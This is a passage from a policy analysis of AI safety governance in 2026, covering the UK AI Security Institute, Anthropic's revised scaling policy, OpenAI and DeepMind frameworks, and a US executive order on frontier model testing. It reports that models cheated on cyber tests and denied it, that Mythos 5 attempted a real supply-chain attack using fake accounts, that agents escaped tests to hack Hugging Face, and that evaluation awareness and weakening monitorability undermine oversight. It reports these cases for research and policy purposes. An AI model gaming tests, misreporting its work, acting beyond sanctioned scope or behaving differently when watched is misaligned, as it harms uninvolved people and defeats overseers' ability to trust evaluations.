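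AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. But it is vulnerable because AI companies compete for the same staff. In its 2026 report *Guardrails for growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the institute's work had depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that both needed protection.

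The institute tests models before and after release and passes its findings to the developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. No statute requires a company to take part. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about incidents. It also does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

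Even so, companies have given the institute generous access. In 2026 it tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model with their protections against cyberattacks switched off. A legal right of access could ensure that the institute receives models on time, but a company that resented the requirement might not help this much. But it is easier for companies to be generous while a bad result does them little harm, and the arrangement would come under much more strain if a finding threatened to delay a major product.

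### The law that did not arrive

The governing Labour Party had promised to change those terms. Its 2024 manifesto committed it to binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, repeated the aim more vaguely. In November 2026 the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

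Pressure for a law grew that autumn. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the incident and whether the government still thought companies' voluntary commitments were enough. In a letter to the business committee later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

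*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in October ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. A few days later, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described planned changes to existing legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. At the end of November Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute. The one law he promised to pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services, data centers and IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill mostly regulates the likely targets of an AI-assisted attack rather than the companies that build the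 models.

Several of the ten gaps the committee listed in Britain's framework correspond to parts of the program's original design. The government has no statutory power to obtain a model for testing, cannot require evidence of safety before release and cannot halt a deployment. The committee also called for controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased models, which come closest to a scaling condition.

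But the committee acknowledged that the developers of most advanced models are based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Google DeepMind, based in London, is a partial exception. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would find it much harder to stop a training run in Texas. The committee therefore wanted an international convention alongside domestic law.

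### Thirty models and a forty-fold improvement

The institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests of more than 30 frontier systems. The models' knowledge of chemistry and biology was well beyond that of people with PhDs, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Agents that could use search tools or run code were becoming useful for parts of biological design. These results are closer to the program's original concerns than the American institute's comparisons of Chinese and American models are.

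The institute also measured how long its red team needed to find a universal (general-purpose) jailbreak. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

A safeguard that takes experts several hours to defeat is a real obstacle to most people, but it does not meet Karnofsky's standard for weapons advice, which requires that even a determined user reliably fail to get it. The institute had produced the kind of evidence needed for an if-then commitment, but no British rule made any decision depend on it, and the government stressed that the report was not meant to recommend policy.

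### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Cheating makes scores harder to interpret because a model can appear to have a skill it lacks, so testers have to check how it reached the answer.

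A more serious problem came to light the same month. The institute had given Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Staff had left the internet connection on because a real attacker would have one. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

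The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted such code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but the institute had let a safety test put uninvolved people at risk.

The institute published an incident report on 4 August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It could resume most testing around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). No law required any of this. The institute deserves credit for responding quickly and candidly,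 though Britain went without some of the tests it most needed for about two months.

Its next published test of this kind was entirely simulated. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute checked whether the model would also carry out unsanctioned attacks during a cybersecurity exercise. It used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole computer environment, so no action could reach a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The testers had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the result describes what the model attempts, not what a customer could have made the released product do.

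Simulation is safer, but it makes it harder to judge whether a model has done anything wrong when it attacks someone it believes to be simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this problem by rebuilding the July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers recommended that testers treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

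### Models that suspect a test

Good behavior in a test is harder to interpret than bad behavior when a model can recognize that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. On 2 December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before release. In 96 percent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) also reported the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

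A deliberately pessimistic example shows why this weakens a clean result. Suppose a model always behaves well when it considers that it may be in a test, and misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it never considered this in 100 test runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior would be 0.9^100, or less than one in 30,000. If it did so in 96 of the runs, only the other four could reveal misbehavior, and the chance of a clean result would be 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, even though the model was not safe.

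Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model may consider that a situation could be a test without being convinced of it, and it may notice a test and still act as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's own figure for the model is lower because it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts from the company's automated audit, internal readouts connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share for earlier models was 32 to 36 percent.

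The blogger complains that Anthropic published how often the model is aware of being tested but little about whether that awareness makes it behave better or worse, and by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot know how far to discount a good result. Ideally, a model would behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which would make its awareness harmless.

Anthropic and the institute have already disagreed over a case like this. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their follow-up to the July incident, and both saw newer models behave better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they differed on whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognizing that they were being tested. Better training would mean the newer models are safer, but an improvement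 that came from recognizing the test might not last outside it.

The difficulty is most serious for alignment evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do. Tests of dangerous capabilities are less affected, since a model that solves a hard hacking problem has shown that it can, however it interpreted the problem's purpose. Failing such a problem is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability if it might have had a reason not to try. Anthropic has argued that evaluations often give ambiguous results.

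The institute has responded by relying less on a single verdict before release and putting more effort into oversight during use. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another's actions and written reasoning so that it can block harmful steps. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, drew on 25 expert interviews and covered audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but it is becoming less dependable as a fallback for imperfect tests.

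AISI also wants developers to adopt better practices before they have a finished model to test. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offered to work with them on practices that could later inform formal standards, and said explicitly that it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

### The network abroad

Britain had always intended to do this work with other countries. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In December 2025 the network, like the UK institute, dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

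The network's joint exercises have mostly been about how to test models. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to see why laboratories get different results from the same model. The tests covered academic knowledge, false statements and performance in several languages. An exercise in July 2025 tested agents in areas including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. This work is useful because no government will act on another's test result unless it trusts the method. However, the members have no shared threshold for danger and have not agreed to do anything when a model fails.

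Britain has also been making agreements with individual countries. AISI lists a May 2026 agreement with Australia's AI Safety Institute on evaluation practice and shared findings, and a joint statement with Germany in June. Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other governments. He wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" under which developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts could check their work. The compact is still a proposal, and the United States and China would both have to accept it.

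### Influence without authority

The institute contributed a good deal to the compact. On 29 November 2026 it sent Burnham a letter, and he read from it to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this judgment highly uncertain. It added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham had the letter published, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair himself, and questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks.

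The UK institute is stronger evidence than the American one that the program survived. Its testers kept their access and their concern with loss of control, and they could tell the public that things were going badly. Their findings also had some effect, since they reached the prime minister and developers have used them to improve safeguards.

The conclusion that the program lost force fits Britain less well, because the institute never had binding power. Britain failed to give it any. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra attempted more unsanctioned attacks than its predecessors, but OpenAI still decided whether to release the model. If the institute had concluded that the model was too dangerous to release, it could only have advised the company, warned ministers and published its reasons.

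## Company scaling policies after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Neither institute could hold a model back, so whether test results affected scaling depended on the companies' own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. The conclusion that the program lost force therefore depends heavily on how Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026.

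### How a test could stop a training run

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its models in 2023 had ASL-2 safeguards, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. When a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic was supposed to apply the next level's safeguards, or pause if they weren't ready. It left ASL-4 and beyond mostly undefined, and Anthropic (2026) later explained that the company had hoped to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

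The rules also had to stop a model from crossing a threshold unnoticed between rounds of tests. Anthropic tracked "effective compute", which counts both extra computing power and more efficient algorithms, and tested again after every fourfold increase or every three months. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the threshold, so Anthropic would test it again before it could become dangerous.

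Anthropic didn't run the tests exactly this way. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Version 2.0 of the policy, published at the same time, dropped the fixed margin and tests and extended the testing interval from three months to six. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

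The link between tests and scaling had begun to weaken before Trump took office, mainly because of the state of the science. Anthropic said it could not confidently predict how large a margin it needed. Version 2.0 of its scaling policy also widened the escape clause, though using it would require the company to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

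Holden Karnofsky, who had written the fullest account of if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite of the scaling policy that Anthropic published on 24 February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, he said the biggest change was the move away from an implied commitment to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) centers on a table that lists capability thresholds, what Anthropic will do at each one regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could significantly help people with a basic science degree make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. These include classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic thinks the whole industry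 should provide a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and it expects to meet that standard itself.

The two columns differ much more at higher thresholds. For models that can help expert teams make new kinds of weapons, the industry column lists security good enough to resist theft by states, roughly Level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. In its own column, Anthropic promises only to extend ASL-3 protections to more kinds of requests, study the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with a high level of safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones, but now starts with a lower level that it will raise only if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

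In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic makes no promise for the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one of them is careless, though it may still choose to pause.

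The other new parts concern disclosure. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not treat as binding. Anthropic has met some of these goals. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched its planned research projects on unconventional security methods. Another goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early.

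Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering both public models and the more dangerous internal ones. It must describe the remaining risk, say whether it has crossed any threshold and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must also approve the report if those two officers rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger its rivals already pose. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge its conclusions.

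Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated research; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
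| 3.4 | 8 July | Rewrote the threshold for automated research; required disclosure of every redaction; guaranteed the full report to at least 200 employees, where all regular-clearance staff had been due to see it |

The April revisions gave outsiders and the Trust somewhat more power, while the later ones changed the thresholds as the models approached them. The weapons threshold in version 3.0 applied to AI that could "significantly help" capable teams. Since May it has applied to AI that could stand in for scarce, world-class experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that in August Anthropic said its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The May revision appears to have loosened the threshold in this respect, but it tightened it in another. Version 3.0 counted only weapons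 far more destructive than COVID-19, while the new text counts weapons about as destructive.

### One threshold under both versions

Company policies on AI that does AI research show most clearly how much changed. Such a model could speed up the development of its successors so much that safety work can't keep up. It could also sabotage that work if it had goals of its own.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
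|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress at double speed, plausibly because of AI and likely to accelerate further |
| What Anthropic owes | An affirmative case that identifies the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better red-teaming, and Risk Reports with outside review |
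| If it can't deliver | An implied pause, subject to the escape clause | Delay only in the two situations in the appendix |

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage rather than rely on that judgment alone. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its scaling policy abolished the threshold, so Anthropic never had to meet the old requirement for a model that had clearly crossed it.

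The new threshold is much higher. Anthropic uses "double speed" to mean making two years' normal progress in one year. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A company at double speed would increase effective compute 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because progress also depends on other things, such as the supply of chips.

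Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold further. Suppose research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI doubled it back to the old pace. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because the overall pace would not have changed. It wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace may simply continue. The drawback is that a company could come to rely heavily on AI to do its research without meeting the threshold.

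Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (2026) describes the situation on 15 July, a week after that change. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and said its models did not meet the threshold, according to Webull. AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests had "saturated", meaning that models scored so well that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

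For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR checked the section against a private version of the report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

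In a filing to financial regulators on 10 November, ahead of its stock market flotation, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted by Zinner. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible, because the filing concerns the company's whole research effort rather than a single model. But they leave it unclear which duties now apply, since both the compulsory outside review and the promises to delay depend on a highly capable *model*. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications.

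Anthropic still writes something close to the affirmative case that version 2.2 of its scaling policy required, and it now does so without waiting for a model to reach a threshold. Its August Risk Report makes the case about misalignment in eight numbered claims, for example that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. However, Anthropic no longer has to stop work if the case fails.

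### Who checks the reports

These policies now rely heavily on disclosure, so the value of the reports depends on how well outsiders scrutinize them. In one encouraging early case, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, and METR updated its review to cover them.

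The terms of these reviews gave reviewers much less independence than the policy envisages. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers' conclusions did not change. On the more important subject, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible, but the redactions mean that outsiders must take METR's word for the findings. The Trust has not used its new power to request a review of its own.

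Anthropic's risk reports reveal embarrassing problems that the company had no duty to disclose, which is why Mowshowitz, initially a skeptic, came to welcome them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For example, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's troubles that summer. The disclosure reflects well on the company's candor, but the episode undermines Anthropic's argument in the report that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model.

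### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic said it abandoned the old structure because evaluations were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could achieve some of the safeguards alone.

Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but, as Karnofsky had warned, this didn't establish whether they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long trial involving laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Measurement has since become harder in other fields too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the skills that matter for AI research have become harder to measure.

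Unclear test results are a real problem but a weak reason for giving up a pause. Karnofsky himself proposed a buffer to deal with them, and Anthropic had used one when it added safeguards without being sure it needed them. Anthropic said the ambiguity weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act, which explains why the thresholds failed to build a consensus about risk but not why Anthropic had to drop its own promise.

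Anthropic was largely right about the politics of February 2026, when discussion of safety had gained little traction in Washington. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should lobby harder for it, and that Anthropic did less than its own reasoning called for. The political climate also began to change within two months, after the release of Mythos. Anthropic has since become a more active advocate. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law should require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with employee-like access, and limits on the speed of development. Critics had been less pleased with a leaked draft bill from the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would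 have overridden so much state law.

Anthropic argued that some safeguards are beyond any one company's reach, citing RAND's judgment that Level 5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is currently impossible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The argument is strong for Level 5, but version 3.0 also moved Level 4 into the industry column, and the RAND quotation doesn't cover that level. A pause was also meant for cases in which a company cannot supply the safeguards a model needs.

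A fourth argument, made in the policy itself, is more important. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier, and on whether its presence there leads other developers to move faster.

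Williams and Freund also argue that a company has a strong incentive not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold when doing so would mean enormous costs or a pause. Anthropic's conduct in November gives this some support. Nine days before its flotation, an awkward moment, it declared that its most important threshold had been met. It might have found that much harder if the declaration had obliged it to stop work.

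### From mixed approval to open distrust

Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, but it would then lose its position. It could keep the promise and invoke the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate the risk. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer more transparency. They preferred the third option but still wanted firmer unilateral commitments, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval before the release of very capable models. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones.

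Mowshowitz judged the change more harshly, because many people had relied on the old promises when they made important decisions. In his commentary on the August report, he predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds fail to capture. On that view, the policies are useful as evidence of how a company thinks, but they no longer bind it in advance, as if-then commitments were meant to do.

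On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control (Center for AI Safety (2026), *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*). The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*).

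The signers do not all want the same thing. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a leading campaigner for faster AI development, among them. The statement is therefore better evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic than of agreement on what the company should have promised. The next day Nate Soares, who has long argued that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, made a more precise objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the name So8res (2026). AI companies say they cannot stop the race and can only run it more safely than others. Soares replied that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race necessary.

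Amodei set out the company's position on 30 November. He wrote that halting AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. In November he added some steps that Anthropic would take alone.

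Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports that the company also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days absurdly little. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, in which case the six waiting periods would add 84 days in total.

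### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's policy comes closer to requiring a pause than Anthropic's now does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two grades. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One rated "Critical" also needs them during development, so if OpenAI cannot provide them, it has to stop development. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

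Google DeepMind still treats a halt as one possible response among several. In the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, it added that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. That goes further than OpenAI's clause because it requires neither a specific act by a rival nor a public announcement. The company has not yet had to show how it would act at its two thresholds for AI research. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, it reported that Gemini 4 Argon, one of its strongest models, had reached neither.

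All three leading developers therefore make some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. One careless company could lead the others to weaken those safeguards without breaking any promises.

### When a test result changed a release

The clearest example of the old system at work came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but could no longer rule it out. The safeguards did not stop the release or delay it for long. Anthropic did build better classifiers to block dangerous requests, and says the policy pushed it to do so. About a week before the release, it had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats did not depend on such insiders, but the change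 made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

That July, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry and added safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

The next restriction was much larger and followed no such rule. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because of its hacking skills. Weeks earlier, version 3.0 of the scaling policy had removed all mention of cyber operations, which the old policy had listed only as a subject for further assessment. The test results prompted the decision, but Anthropic's managers used their own judgment and could have decided differently without breaking any promise.

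The best example of a scaling condition came from OpenAI, which said on 7 August that it had paused parts of Astra's development after internal tests showed major progress in hacking and in programming by autonomous agents. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the model had passed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Pausing in response to such results is close to what Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders could not check whether the new safeguards justified resuming development.

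Eleven days after that announcement, OpenAI said it would slow its development more generally while it overhauled its research and training systems. X-Risk Daily attributes this to the Hugging Face hack in July, an accident that prompted a broader slowdown than any evaluation had. In the same week OpenAI also delayed a model's release for a safety review.

In November Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could catch up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This came nine months after the company gave up its commitment to pause, and it had also postponed a training run. It had announced that it had met its research threshold, and the Financial Times reported that it had activated part of the scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt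 säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

These measures limit scaling more than anything Anthropic did under the old policy. However, the company has not named a test that a model must pass before the 14-day wait or the six-week delay ends. Anthropic slowed down voluntarily and can speed up again, for instance if a rival releases something better.

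## Executive Order 14409 and its voluntary tests of frontier models

On 2 June 2026, sixteen months after revoking President Biden's order on AI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It sets up voluntary government tests of the hacking abilities of the most capable AI models before their release. Some critics think the scheme is too weak to catch a dangerous model. Others think it gives the president something close to a licensing power that Congress never granted.

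### How the administration came to write its own order

The order grew out of alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic said AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026). Anthropic gave only a limited set of partners access to the model, for defensive work, so that they had time to repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The order later adopted much the same plan.

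By early May the government was signing more testing agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first to beat China. But on 21 May the White House pulled the planned order and began revising it toward voluntary sharing of models, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026). Press reports said Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had lobbied by phone, which the White House did not confirm.

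The earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the signed order gives it up to 30. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says this is probably an improvement because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. Testers have less time, but companies are more likely to volunteer for a review that won't make their products obsolete before release.

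Trump did not present the order as a reversal. In its opening section, he takes credit for removing the previous administration's constraints and says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The Brennan Center (2026) described the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it had to get involved. Hacking was probably the easiest risk for such an administration to act on, because it could treat it as a matter of defending American networks.

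### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and Homeland Security 60 days to build the voluntary testing scheme. Defense was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the Commerce Department, whose institute had worked with developers on testing since 2024, but Commerce did not share the lead.

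The departments had to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not otherwise define that term, so outsiders cannot tell which models qualify.

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defense officials. The wording clearly lets the NSA's director set the threshold. It is less clear that it also gives the director the final decision on each model, although Mingyan Liu reads it that way in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

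The departments then had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

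The period can last at most thirty days, so a developer could offer just two days. It ends when the trusted partners get the model. The public may get it later, although news reports often describe the period as the month before public release.

The last sentence of section 3 bars officials from reading the section as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It doesn't stop them from restricting a model under another law, and a later provision preserves the powers that statutes already give federal departments. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

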